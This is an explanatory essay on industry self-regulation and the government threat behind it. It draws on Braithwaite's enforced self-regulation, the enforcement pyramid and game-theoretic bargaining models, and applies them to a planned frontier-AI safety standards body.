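# Enforced self-regulation and the government threat behind industry safety bodies

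## What self-regulation under a government threat means

In self-regulation, an industry or a single firm writes and applies the rules for its own conduct. Stockbrokers, advertisers, film studios and chemical makers have all set up bodies to do this. Defenders argue that people in a trade understand it better than officials do and can change a rule faster than a parliament can. Critics reply that people who police themselves are too lenient. Many scholars of regulation think an industry body can do real good, but mainly when a government is ready to step in if the body fails.

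This became a practical question for artificial intelligence in 2026. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, from unnamed sources, that the three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working with the other two on the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, and they have not set out what enforcement powers the new body would have, as Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States under a federal agency, the Securities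 and Exchange Commission, which can reject its rules. Whether to expect the AI body to work without such an agency depends on how much of an industry body's effect comes from the agency above it, and on what "work" means.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Under pure self-regulation, the industry both writes the rules and enforces them. In the United States, for example, the film studios' trade association runs the ratings scheme, and no federal law requires a studio to submit a film for rating or a cinema to turn a child away.

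Under supervised self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and enforces them day to day, but a public agency oversees it. In the United States, for example, a broker that offers ordinary brokerage accounts almost certainly belongs to FINRA, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Americans call a body like FINRA a self-regulatory organization, or SRO. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl use the term "regulated self-regulation" for a similar arrangement, in which private parties make policy within a framework set by legislation.

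In co-regulation, public officials and private parties make the rules jointly. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel, 2010) gives the example of negotiations, common in parts of Europe, in which a government, trade unions and employers' associations settle labour questions.

Direct regulation is at the far end, where the state writes the rules and enforces them. Restaurant hygiene works this way in most places. The health department sets the standard, and its inspector can shut the kitchen. Australia would also regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) directly if parliament enacts a plan the government announced in November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan as a set of mandatory duties with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

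"Enforced self-regulation", a well-known scheme from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, does not fit neatly on this line. Each firm writes its own rules, as in self-regulation, but a public regulator approves them and the state then punishes violations as legal offences.

Börzel distinguishes voluntary agreements that firms make while a government watches from private self-regulation with no public involvement, which she regards as rare. Two industry bodies could have the same charter, staff and rulebook and differ only in what a government would do if they failed, and the claim that self-regulation needs a government threat is about that difference.

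### Free riding and adverse selection

Even if a good reputation is worth money to an industry, its members may not protect it without a government threat, because they share the reputation while each pays for its own precautions.

Suppose an industry has ten firms, and proper safety precautions cost each firm $10 million a year. Each firm that takes them makes the public trust the whole industry a little more, which is worth $2 million a year to every one of the ten. If all ten take precautions, each gains $20 million and spends $10 million, for a net gain of $10 million. If one firm quietly stops, it still gains $18 million from the other nine firms' precautions and spends nothing, so it is $8 million better off, while the net gain of each other firm falls to $8 million. Whatever the other firms do, stopping saves a firm $10 million and loses it $2 million. If every firm reasons this way,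 they all stop and gain nothing, although each would have gained $10 million if all had taken precautions.

Economists call this free riding. Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, describe the general form, a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which everyone acts sensibly but ends up worse off than at the start. They give the real example of inflationary spirals among competing labour unions, where each union pushes for its own raise and rising prices cancel the gains. They also recall the economist Mancur Olson's argument that the most widely shared interests are the hardest to organize, because each person's contribution makes so little difference to what that person gets.

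An industry body can try to change this calculation with a penalty. In the example, any sanction that costs a firm more than $8 million would make precautions the better choice. But a voluntary body can't collect a fine larger than membership is worth to a firm, because the firm can resign instead. Some firms never join. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on AI safety and argued that each company should answer for its own products. That is a position of principle and doesn't prove free riding, but a company that stayed outside would still share in any public trust the body earned.

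Adverse selection concerns which firms join. The term comes from insurance, where the people keenest to buy a policy tend to be those who expect to claim on it. A safety badge can likewise appeal most to firms that have a bad record or expect trouble, because it reassures customers and gives the firm something to cite when a legislator asks questions. A firm with an excellent and well-known record gains little from it. If the body does not check applicants and expel members that fall short, it may fill up with firms that joined to deflect scrutiny. Once outsiders notice, the badge is worth less, and the careful members have less reason to stay.

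The two problems can look alike from outside, but they call for different remedies and leave different traces in data. Free riding is a change in what a firm does, and the cure is a penalty for breaking the rules. Adverse selection can make a body's members look worse than non-members even if no firm has changed its conduct at all, and the cure is a test at the door. (Political scientists sometimes use "adverse selection" for another thing. Héritier and Lehmkuhl mean by it the risk that a government hands a task to the wrong private body.)

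### The shadow of hierarchy

The "shadow of hierarchy" is the usual name for the effect on private parties of knowing that the state can impose a rule if they fail to agree or to perform. "Hierarchy" here means the power to make decisions that others must obey. Political scientists credit the phrase to Fritz Scharpf, the German scholar who also co-wrote the paper on coordination above. *Games Real Actors Could Play* (Scharpf, 1994) examines negotiations inside a larger structure, either a hierarchical organization or a standing network. For example, two departments of the same ministry may bargain as equals in a dispute, but both know that the minister can end the argument, so neither gains much by stalling.

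Börzel applies the argument to companies, citing Scharpf and his colleague Renate Mayntz. Firms have little reason to cooperate unless a government can credibly threaten to legislate, in which case the likely alternative to cooperating is a rule that someone else writes. In European energy policy, for example, the European Commission left much of the detailed work to a forum of regulators and companies, according to Héritier and Lehmkuhl, but always kept the threat of legislation available for when the forum deadlocked.

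Héritier and Lehmkuhl stress that such threats are uncertain, and that firms respond both to how likely legislators are to act and to what the resulting law would look like. A mild law that is sure to come may influence a company as much as a harsh one that probably will not. Héritier and Lehmkuhl also allow for inducements, such as official recognition for a private standard.

Divisions within a government can weaken its threat to legislate. When the Commission dealt with waste from the plastics and paper industries, its environment department wanted legislation and its enterprise department preferred self-regulation. Héritier and Lehmkuhl conclude that this disagreement made the threat less believable. Drawing on the theory of delegation, they also hypothesize that officials lose control as the technology grows more complex, which can weaken the threat too.

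A less obvious weakness is that a threat against the whole industry can still leave a firm better off stopping. In the example of the ten firms, suppose the government threatens a law that would cost each firm $30 million, and one firm's lapse raises the chance of the law by ten percentage points. The expected cost to that firm is $3 million. With the $2 million of lost trust, stopping costs $5 million and saves $10 million, so the firm stops. The whole industry benefits from avoiding the law, so each firm can free ride on the others' efforts to avoid it. The answer changes if one lapse raises the chance of the law by more than about 27 points, which is easier to imagine in an industry of three or four large companies than in one of several hundred. It also changes if the government can punish the offending firm alone, with a fine or the loss of a licence. Writers who refer to a "government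 backstop" often do not say whether they mean a threat against the industry or against the individual firm.

Börzel concludes from the theory that private governance should do worst where it is most needed, because people turn to it where the state is weak, and a weak state casts little shadow. A weak government also has reason to fear capture, in which private parties come to steer the officials who are supposed to watch them. She leaves the question open, suggesting that other things might substitute for the state's shadow, such as market pressure, an outside hierarchy or the ties of a traditional community. *Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse 2010) likewise argues that private governance can function without a strong shadow if there is a substitute for it.

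### Founding, compliance and results

"Self-regulation needs a government threat" can mean that without a threat nobody would found the industry body, that without one its members would not follow its rules, or that without one the industry would get no safer. People often confuse these claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

On founding, the evidence is mostly history: who threatened what, and when the industry acted. The plastics and paper cases are a good illustration. Héritier studied them with Sandra Eckert, and in the summary that Héritier and Lehmkuhl give, the makers of PVC, a common plastic, set up their recycling scheme in response to a threat of legislation, and the paper industry set up its own in response to a threat to make legislation stricter. Campaigns by outside groups mattered only for PVC. This fits the theory well, though two industries cannot show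 that a threat is always necessary. The planned AI body may turn out to be a case on the other side. By Stan's account the companies went ahead on their own after a draft White House order, which was to have supplied the federal oversight they wanted, failed to win enough support within the administration. A government that declines a role is hardly threatening to take one. (Other governments, or a later Congress, might still worry the companies, so the case is not clean.)

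Compliance is a separate matter, partly because the threat of legislation is strongest just before the industry makes its promise. Once the promise has headed off the bill, officials turn to other work, and restarting the legislation takes years. In both the plastics and paper industries, the government did little to monitor the schemes or punish failure. The PVC scheme performed poorly, but the paper scheme performed well because market incentives also encouraged firms to comply. The paper scheme's success is hard to reconcile with Héritier and Lehmkuhl's statement, in one place, that carrying out such schemes requires at least a weak shadow of hierarchy. The two cases support a narrower conclusion, that schemes are likely to perform poorly when compliance costs money and the government isn't checking.

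A threat could therefore be needed at one stage and not the other. Firms might need a threat to found a body, which then works well because of their commercial self-interest. Or they might found one willingly, for their reputation, and keep its rules only when a regulator can punish them.

Results are the hardest to establish, and much of the literature does not try to. Héritier and Lehmkuhl ask whether the shadow of hierarchy makes private governance effective, but they define performance, in a note, as decisions plus the first steps to carry them out, such as spending money or hiring staff. This definition leaves out long-term changes in behaviour, so a scheme could score well on it without preventing any accidents.

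Even full compliance does not show that a safety body has reduced accidents. The members wrote the rules and may have written down what they were already doing, or the whole industry may have been improving for other reasons. If accidents among a body's members fall from ten a year to eight, the body can truthfully announce a drop of a fifth. But if accidents at similar firms outside it fell from ten to seven over the same years, there is no sign that membership helped. Crediting the body requires this comparison with outside firms. Crediting the government threat also requires comparing industries or periods that had a threat with those that did not.

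The threat can also make accident data less reliable. A firm that expects an accident report to lead to a new law or a fine has a reason not to file it. Where a safety body relies on what its members choose to disclose, fewer recorded accidents may mean that firms are safer or that they are reporting fewer of their accidents.

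## Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

Under John Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, the government threatens the individual firm rather than the industry as a whole. Braithwaite (1982) argued in *Enforced Self-Regulation* that no government could afford enough inspectors to watch every mine, laboratory and set of accounts, and that companies could do far more of this work themselves. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, head office sent a team of inspectors twice a year, usually three people, who arrived without warning and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew about the visit in advance.

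Companies are able to police themselves but are not always willing to. A company left to itself will usually stop a violation that costs it money or costs nothing to fix, but it will often ignore the rest. Braithwaite wanted to use what companies know about their own operations without trusting their motives.

### The 1982 scheme, step by step

Under enforced self-regulation, the law would require a coal company to write safety rules for its own mines, fitted to their seams and machinery. The company would send these rules to a regulatory agency, which would approve them or return them as too weak. Miners, citizens' groups and other interested parties could comment before the agency decided. The legislature would set a minimum standard. It might tell the agency to run its approvals so as to halve deaths and injuries in coal mines by a certain year.

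The company would then pay for its own inspectors, in a compliance group independent of the managers who run the mines. The group would look for violations, tell management to fix them and recommend discipline for the people responsible. If management refused, the head of the group would have to report the refusal to the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime. Public inspectors would still make some spot checks in the mines, but their main job would be to audit the compliance group, including whether it was independent and how many violators the company had disciplined. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence, and the government would concentrate its prosecutions on companies that undermined their own inspectors.

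The duty to report separates this arrangement from an ordinary compliance department. A manager who wants to ignore a warning about a mine roof knows that the agency will hear of it, because the person who gave the warning risks prosecution by staying silent. Braithwaite expected most managers to give in, since a public fight would cost more than the repair. His example was Kepone, a chemical that earned its maker, Allied Chemical, about $600,000 a year in profit. Illegal dumping of Kepone into a river cost the company almost $30 million.

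A company's inspectors may write less frankly if they know that officials will read their reports. American drug companies made this objection when the Food and Drug Administration required testing laboratories to set up internal quality units in 1978, and the agency agreed not to ask for the units' findings in routine inspections. As a compromise, Braithwaite proposed letting a company keep its inspectors' reports private as long as it followed their advice. He admitted that the government would then be knowingly leaving evidence of lawbreaking in private files, but he thought this acceptable because, without frank reports, nobody would learn of most of the violations.

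Both halves of the scheme already existed, but nobody had combined them. (The European Union's rules for frontier AI now combine parts of both.) The drug-testing rules made companies police themselves, but the government wrote the standards. In aviation, airlines wrote operating procedures for each new route, governments approved them, and a breach could bring a fine or worse. American mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs. After a roof fall killed a miner, an official of one operator, the Vanhoose Coal Company, went to jail for sixty days for failing to follow an approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking a rule that a company had written and a government had ratified.

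### Strengths and weaknesses on his own account

Braithwaite listed eleven strengths of enforced self-regulation. Four concern the rules, which would fit the company, change faster as business changed, leave room for new methods of control, and cover more hazards than governments manage to regulate. Company accounts show why fit matters. Many countries' laws required only "true and fair" accounts, and prosecutors struggled because the defence could always find an eminent accountant to call a doubtful practice acceptable. A company that had broken its own precise accounting rules could no longer rely on that argument.

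Another three are about the company, which would be more committed to rules it had written, work from one rulebook instead of two, and pay for more of its own policing. The remaining four are about enforcement. Inspectors would catch more offenders, companies would discipline more of them, prosecutors would win convictions more easily, and managers would usually find it easier to comply than to resist.

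He also listed nine weaknesses of the scheme, and answered some better than others. One was that approving a separate rulebook for every company could be very slow, but American officials told him that most mine plans took only a couple of days of staff time, although an unusual one could take thirty. Companies would face paperwork and delay, but a careful company should have written rules already. Courts might refuse to treat private rules as law, though he could point to the Vanhoose case in reply. Some feared that letting rules vary between firms would weaken the law's moral force. He replied that this force comes mostly from the stigma of conviction, and that the scheme would make convictions more common. Others feared that it would give corporations even more power over their employees. He answered that corporations already had that power, and that the scheme would at least subject their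 policies to a public veto. Another objection was that managers often can't make their own staff obey. He thought the backing of the law would help, as it does when a company tells workers to wear helmets.

The other three weaknesses are more serious. A company and its regulator may settle into a cosy local arrangement, because campaigners who would fight a weak national standard won't notice a weak permit for one factory. Braithwaite proposed keeping some limits, such as the maximum level of coal dust in a mine, out of the bargaining. Companies may also draft rules with loopholes that the agency fails to spot. He conceded that there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, although he suspected that short, specific rules would be no easier to evade than long, general ones.

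His early readers worried most about the independence of the compliance group. Management can underfund it, give it the worst offices or make its members miserable. He proposed that compliance staff be hired, promoted and paid by other compliance staff, and he had seen such groups win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. But much of this evidence came from drug companies, where a bad batch can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so top managers had their own reasons to want strict inspectors. A compliance group is likely to have less influence where a lapse mainly hurts strangers.

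Braithwaite meant enforced self-regulation to work alongside other forms of regulation. Small firms can't support an independent compliance group, and dishonest operators on the fringe of the law need outside inspectors. He was content with voluntary self-regulation where little is at stake, because it is the cheapest option.

### The pyramid of sanctions

Braithwaite and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres made enforced self-regulation part of a larger theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted to end a long dispute between people who thought companies obeyed only when punished and people who thought persuasion was enough. Braithwaite's interviews and fieldwork had convinced him that both were right some of the time. One nursing home manager might do something costly for her residents even if nobody would have punished her for not doing it, while another might cut corners whenever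 inspectors wouldn't notice. The same manager could behave either way in different months.

Their answer was for the regulator to adjust its response to the firm's behaviour. In their example, it begins with persuasion. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent loss of the licence. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base and very few at the tip. When a firm starts complying, the regulator moves back down the pyramid and treats it as trustworthy again.

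One reason for regulators to begin with persuasion, even though some firms will cheat, is that it takes fewer resources than punishment. A mine inspectorate that prosecutes everyone spends more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment can also insult people who were trying to do the right thing, so that they stop trying. Friendly inspectors also learn more. In the nursing homes Braithwaite studied in Australia and the United States, staff gave inspectors a useful tip during almost every inspection.

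The threat of punishment is still necessary. Ayres and Braithwaite quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War. He thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the dishonest 5 percent faced a credible threat of punishment. This was one official's impression, not a measurement, but it illustrates the theory's main hope that punishing a few firms will keep the majority honest.

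The middle of the pyramid matters as much as the tip. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air will never do so over a minor breach, and the station knows it. Fines and prosecutions give the regulator a credible next step. Where enforcement is a negotiation, a firm can often save money by holding out for a better deal, even if complying would cost it less than the eventual penalty. These intermediate sanctions give it less reason to hold out, because each delay can bring a harsher penalty.

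The steps also work in different ways. Fines and prosecutions deter a firm that weighs costs against benefits. They may not deter an owner who hates the government so much that he would rather go bankrupt than obey, and some regulators told Braithwaite's team they had met such people. Taking away the licence works even on him, because it stops the firm from operating.

### The pyramid of strategies

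Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole industries. At the base, the government agrees on a goal with an industry and lets it regulate itself. If the industry abuses this freedom, the government moves up to enforced self-regulation, and then to "command regulation", in which the state writes the rules and decides case by case whether to punish. At the top, the state still writes the rules, but punishment is automatic. They compare this to an army that burns the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows the army can't retreat.

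Each step up the pyramid gives the government more power to compel and makes regulation more rigid and hostile. Government and industry would both rather avoid that, so both have a reason to make the lower levels work. The pyramid adds intermediate stages to the shadow of hierarchy, so a government whose threat to legislate fails has options between doing nothing and taking over completely.

Because this pyramid threatens a whole industry, individual firms can be tempted to free ride on the compliance of others. Ayres and Braithwaite expect industry associations to help by disciplining members that free ride on "the regulatory future of the industry", but a government also needs the pyramid of sanctions, which lets it punish individual firms.

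### Tit-for-tat in numbers

Ayres and Braithwaite build on a mathematical case for the same approach by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round the firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses whether to be gentle or tough. A gentle regulator overlooks technical breaches when the firm is serving the purpose of the rule, while a tough one insists on the letter of every rule.

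Suppose the firm's payoffs in each round are as follows.

| | Gentle regulator | Tough regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

In a single round the firm does better by evading, whether the regulator is gentle (5 rather than 3) or tough (1 rather than 0). If the game is repeated, the regulator can play tit-for-tat. It starts gently, then is gentle after each round in which the firm complied and tough after each round in which it evaded.

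The outcome now depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Let w be the weight it gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. If w is 0.8, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 8 today, and the same payoff a round later is worth 6.4. The weight is low if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be another round.

A firm that always complies earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + ... = 3/(1 − w) in total.

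A firm that always evades earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Compliance is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which means w ≥ 1/2.

The firm can cheat more cleverly by evading while the regulator is gentle, complying for one round to earn forgiveness, and then evading again. Its payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − w²). Compliance is at least as good when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, which means w ≥ 2/3.

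A tit-for-tat regulator responds only to the last round, so no other pattern can do better than the best of these three. Steady compliance is therefore the firm's best reply once w reaches two thirds. At w = 0.8, compliance is worth 15, alternating about 13.9 and constant evasion 9. At w = 0.6, alternating is worth about 7.8, compliance 7.5 and constant evasion 6.5. A regulator that checked only whether firms gained from constant evasion would miss the gain from alternating.

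The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Scholz's example of sulphur pollution, complying costs the firm $2 million under a gentle regulator and $4 million under a tough one, while evading costs it $1 million and $3 million respectively. With those figures, complying is better for the firm than either kind of cheating when w is above 1/2.

### What breaks the result

The calculation assumes that the regulator sees every violation. If it notices each one only with probability q, and stays gentle when it notices nothing, compliance is best only if w × q is at least 2/3. Otherwise the firm does better to evade until it is caught, comply once and start again. If the regulator catches 90 percent of violations, compliance is best only for firms with a weight w of at least 0.74. If it catches half, compliance isn't the best reply for any firm, however patient, unless the regulator makes the penalties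 heavier.

An elaborate set of responses to violations is useless if the regulator doesn't know about the violations. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, give the example of sea fishing in England, where boats move around, landing sites are spread along the whole coast, and inspectors can check only a tiny share of vessels and catches. The government relied heavily on fishermen to report their own catches. They widely under-reported them, and nobody knew how much cheating went undetected.

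False alarms also make compliance less attractive. If a regulator or an outside group mistakes a complying firm for a cheat, the firm gets a payoff of 0 instead of 3.

The result also fails without a sufficiently severe penalty. If the worst the regulator can do is impose a small fine, the 1 in the table becomes a 4. A firm that always evades then gets 5 in the first round and 4 in every later round, which is better than the 3 it would get each round by complying, whatever the weight. Even if the law provides a severe penalty at the top of the pyramid, the regulator lacks it in practice if no politician would allow its use. The result also fails if the firm expects to deal with the regulator only once, as a foreign trader passing through customs might, because there is no later round in which to punish it.

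Tit-for-tat also has a problem with catastrophic risks, because it responds only after a firm's first violation. This is fine if the violation is a late report or a missing guard rail, but if it destroys a town, getting tougher afterwards cannot undo the harm. Baldwin and Black therefore say that where a risk could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. They mention the counter-argument that starting with persuasion where possible seems fair to firms and so encourages them to comply willingly, but this helps only if there is time to persuade.

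A better reply is to make the first punishable failure small. A regulator can require approval before a plant opens or a drug goes on sale, and treat a skipped test or a false record as the violation. Persuasion and escalation can then work before the dangerous activity begins. This is somewhat less light-touch than the original design, because firms need permission before they have done anything wrong.

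### The benign big gun

Ayres and Braithwaite claim that the more severe a regulator's ultimate sanction is, the less often it will need to use any severe sanction. They use the term "benign big gun" for a regulator that has enormous powers and is pleasant to deal with.

The idea came from Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's earlier study of ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies. One cluster of agencies could take over banks, halt oil rigs or close broadcasters, but rarely or never used these powers and rarely prosecuted anyone. People described the broadcasting regulator's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

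This is weak evidence that big guns work. As Ayres and Braithwaite admit, the study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency might leave its powers unused because everyone obeys, or because it is too timid to use them. The broadcasting regulator is also an awkward example. Its own chairman called it "a toothless tiger" in 1987, and closing a television station is the sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite themselves cite as too drastic to be credible for most offences.

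A firm's beliefs about its regulator may matter more than the regulator's legal powers. British water inspectors in the early 1980s could rely only on trivial fines, but they talked as though prosecution were inevitable and terrible, and stressed the humiliation of appearing in court. A bluff like this can last for years where companies seldom go to court. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted it would last long in the United States, where a determined company would soon test it.

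### Tripartism

A regulator that deals repeatedly with the same firms can build trust with them, but it can also become too sympathetic to them or take their bribes. Rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion guard against this capture but make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the long relationships and having a public interest group monitor them. They call this arrangement tripartism because the group joins the firm and the regulator as a third party.

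The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. In workplace safety, for example, an elected union representative would walk round the factory with the inspector, attend the meeting afterwards, receive the report, and be able to bring a prosecution if the inspector wouldn't.

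They also model capture, and with the payoffs from the table, a little of it can be enough to make a regulator tolerate evasion. If the regulator has a symmetrical set of payoffs, it gets 3 for being gentle with a complying firm, 5 for being tough with one, 0 for being gentle with an evading firm and 1 for being tough with one. A captured regulator puts some weight, a, on the firm's payoff and the rest on its own. If the firm evades, toughness is worth 1 to the regulator, since both sides get 1, and gentleness is worth 5a, since the firm gets 5 and the regulator gets 0. The regulator therefore prefers to leave the evasion alone once a exceeds one fifth.

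In this model, caring about the firm can help by stopping a regulator from making pointless demands of a firm that already complies. But with these payoffs, that happens only when the regulator puts a weight above two fifths on the firm's interests, and at that weight it already prefers to overlook cheating.

Public interest groups make capture harder. If four groups can each sue, the firm must win over all four as well as the regulator, for the same benefit. Some campaigners will refuse whatever the firm offers. Groups can be captured too, but Ayres and Braithwaite expect rivals inside and outside a group to expose and replace leaders who give in to the firm.

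The opposite worry is that a hostile group will sue even firms that are behaving well. Scholz found, across thirty-four American states, that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that poor enforcement may instead be what leads workers to complain more. They also argue that groups pursue symbolic victories because they have no part in the real decisions, and that giving them one would make them more reasonable. This is plausible for a large trade union with members to satisfy, but less obvious for a small campaign that raises money through conflict.

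### Objections to the theory

Baldwin and Black drew on research into seven areas of British environmental and agricultural enforcement. They accept that the pyramid improved on the old debate over whether to punish or persuade, but think it takes too little into account. They argue that a regulator should consider not only whether the firm complied but also how people in the firm think about rules, what pressure other institutions put on the regulator, how its tools interfere with one another, whether its methods are working, and how all of these are changing.

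Critics of the pyramid argue that competition or the culture of a trade often influences a firm far more than anything a regulator does. If research shows that most violators in an industry ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that regulators are bad at telling in advance who is incorrigible. A firm may be obstructive when one manager is on duty and helpful when another is, and treating it as a villain can turn it into one. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how good the regulator's information is. Where a regulator can easily and reliably identify the cheats, it should start higher up the pyramid with them.

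The theory accounts less well for institutions and resources. In the fisheries case, several bodies with overlapping responsibilities shared the work, and often none had clear priorities. The pyramid saves money on prosecutions, but it provides little guidance on where to send inspectors or how to divide the work. However, Baldwin and Black's alternative requires a lot from such a regulator, and they acknowledge the concern that their analysis may be too demanding to use with real budgets and deadlines.

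They also doubt that a regulator can move up and down the pyramid as smoothly as the diagram suggests. Punishment sours relationships, so returning to friendly persuasion may be hard, and compliance under a constant threat may not really be voluntary. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise the first difficulty. They respond to the second by comparing the regulator to a boss who gives you $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. You know she could fire you for keeping the money, but you feel trusted unless she mentions it. Field studies would have to show whether companies and inspectors really behave like this.

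Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, complains that readers reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid, although gradual escalation had proved hard to carry out. He suggests that officials liked the pyramid because it justified the professional freedom they wanted. Scholars, he suggests, liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without reopening political arguments about capitalism, which had been central to the 1992 book. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned that their theory was not a fixed program. They proposed tripartism partly because they feared that officials would abuse the discretion the pyramids gave them, so a government that adopts the pyramid but leaves out the public interest groups lacks that safeguard.

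Braithwaite kept adding to the theory. His later pyramid of supports runs alongside the pyramid of sanctions and rewards firms for improving, starting with encouragement and praise and rising to prizes or grants. This gives a regulator something to offer firms that already meet the minimum. Networked escalation is meant for regulators too weak to climb the pyramid alone. When such a regulator has no heavier penalty to use, it brings in others who can put pressure on the firm, such as another agency or a campaign group. The state need not hold all the sanctions itself, but somebody in the network must still be able to ensure that a firm loses more by evading the rules than it gains.

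## Economic models of a threatened law

A regulator can use tit-for-tat with firms that already have rules to follow. Economists have also modelled an earlier stage, when an industry acts in the hope of preventing a rule. The threat may come from a legislature considering a bill, campaigners who could organize, or an agency that could investigate the industry's members itself. In each case the industry gives something up only because it expects to lose more otherwise.

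### Bargaining while a bill is pending

Suppose a law to cut pollution would cost an industry $100 million and be worth $150 million to the public. If the industry cut pollution voluntarily, it could choose its own methods and would pay only $0.50 for each dollar of public benefit, compared with about $0.67 under the law. A regulator offers to drop the bill if the industry promises to cut enough pollution voluntarily. For now, this example treats the industry as a single firm.

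If the bill has a 40 percent chance of passing, the industry expects to lose 40 million, so it will spend up to 40 million on a plan that averts the bill. Spending that much would produce public benefits of 80 million. The public expects 60 million from the bill (40 percent of 150 million), so it should accept any plan worth at least that much. Both sides therefore gain from a plan worth between 60 and 80 million to the public. If the bill has only a 10 percent chance, the industry will spend at most 10 million and the public should accept anything above 15 million, so the plan will be worth between 15 and 20 million.

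| Chance of the law | Least the public should accept | Most the industry will offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 20 |
| 40% | 60 | 80 |
| 75% | 112.5 | 150 |
| 100% | 150 | 200 |

The example follows a model by the economists Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator and a polluter negotiate first, and if they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with some probability. In an earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they showed that with one firm a deal that benefits both sides always exists, but the amount of clean-up depends on how likely the law is. If the law is likely enough, the deal can reach the "first-best" level, the one that best balances costs and benefits for society, though nothing guarantees this. In the example, no deal can match the law's 150 unless the law has at least a 75 percent chance. At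 75 percent, the regulator must still win everything the industry is willing to give to reach 150, and an industry that bargains well will concede only 112.5.

This depends on voluntary action being cheaper than the law. If voluntary action cost 0.8 per unit of benefit, an industry facing a 40 percent chance of legislation could provide only 50 units of benefit by spending 40, and the public would rather wait for the law. The industry and the public must also roughly agree on how likely the law is. An industry that puts the chance at 20 percent will offer at most 40 units of benefit, which a public that puts it at 40 percent should refuse.

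Free riding makes a deal less likely when several firms are involved, as Segerson and Miceli found, but it does not always rule one out. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint pollution target or face a tax. They found that some firms still have reason to take part while others free ride.

Suppose there are ten firms, the tax would cost each of them 10, and meeting the target costs 36 in total, split equally among the firms that take part. Four firms would pay 9 each, less than the tax. If one left, the other three would pay 12 each, so they would give up and all ten would pay the tax. The four therefore stay. A fifth member would soon leave, because the other four would carry on without it. So four firms meet the target and the other six pay nothing.

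In the earlier example of ten firms, a lapse raised the chance of a law by only ten percentage points, and every firm stopped taking precautions. In this case, each of the four firms knows that leaving would certainly trigger the tax. A threat against a whole industry can work if a few firms are each needed to meet the target.

### Keeping the promise after the bill is gone

Once the regulator drops the bill, the industry has what it wanted, but keeping its promise still costs money. Suppose it promised the cheapest acceptable plan in the 40 percent case, which costs 30, while the law would cost it 100. It will keep the promise only if breaking it has more than a 30 percent chance of bringing the law back.

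If officials have only a half chance of noticing a breach, the law must be more than 60 percent likely to return once they notice, rather than 30 percent, for the firm to keep its promise. Delay also weakens the threat. If a new bill would take two years and the firm gives each year 0.8 of the weight of the year before, a law that would cost it 100 then counts as a cost of 64 now, and the required chance rises from 30 percent to about 47 percent. With both the half chance of detection and the two-year delay, the firm would keep its promise only if the law were about 94 percent certain to return after discovery.

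A regulator who foresees this should not drop the bill in exchange for only a promise. The regulator can keep the bill pending until the firm has bought and installed the equipment, an investment that is hard to reverse. Or the legislature can pass the law now and suspend it for as long as the industry meets its targets, so that nobody has to win the political fight again. A few American states have tried something similar with farm pollution, holding mandatory rules in reserve in case voluntary measures fail.

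### Doing just enough to keep opponents at home

An industry may regulate itself before anyone has proposed a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms facing consumers who want regulation but must pay to enter politics. The firms first choose their voluntary restraints. The consumers see these and decide whether to organize. If they do, the two sides compete to influence the law.

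Suppose campaigners for the same law must spend 45 on organizing before the bill has its 40 percent chance of passing. They expect 60 from the bill, a net gain of 15, so they organize. But if the industry first takes lasting action worth 37.5 to the public, the law would add only 112.5. Forty percent of that is 45, which equals the cost of organizing, so the campaigners have no reason to go ahead. The industry has spent 18.75 to avoid an expected loss of 40, and the public gets 37.5 instead of an expected net gain of 15.

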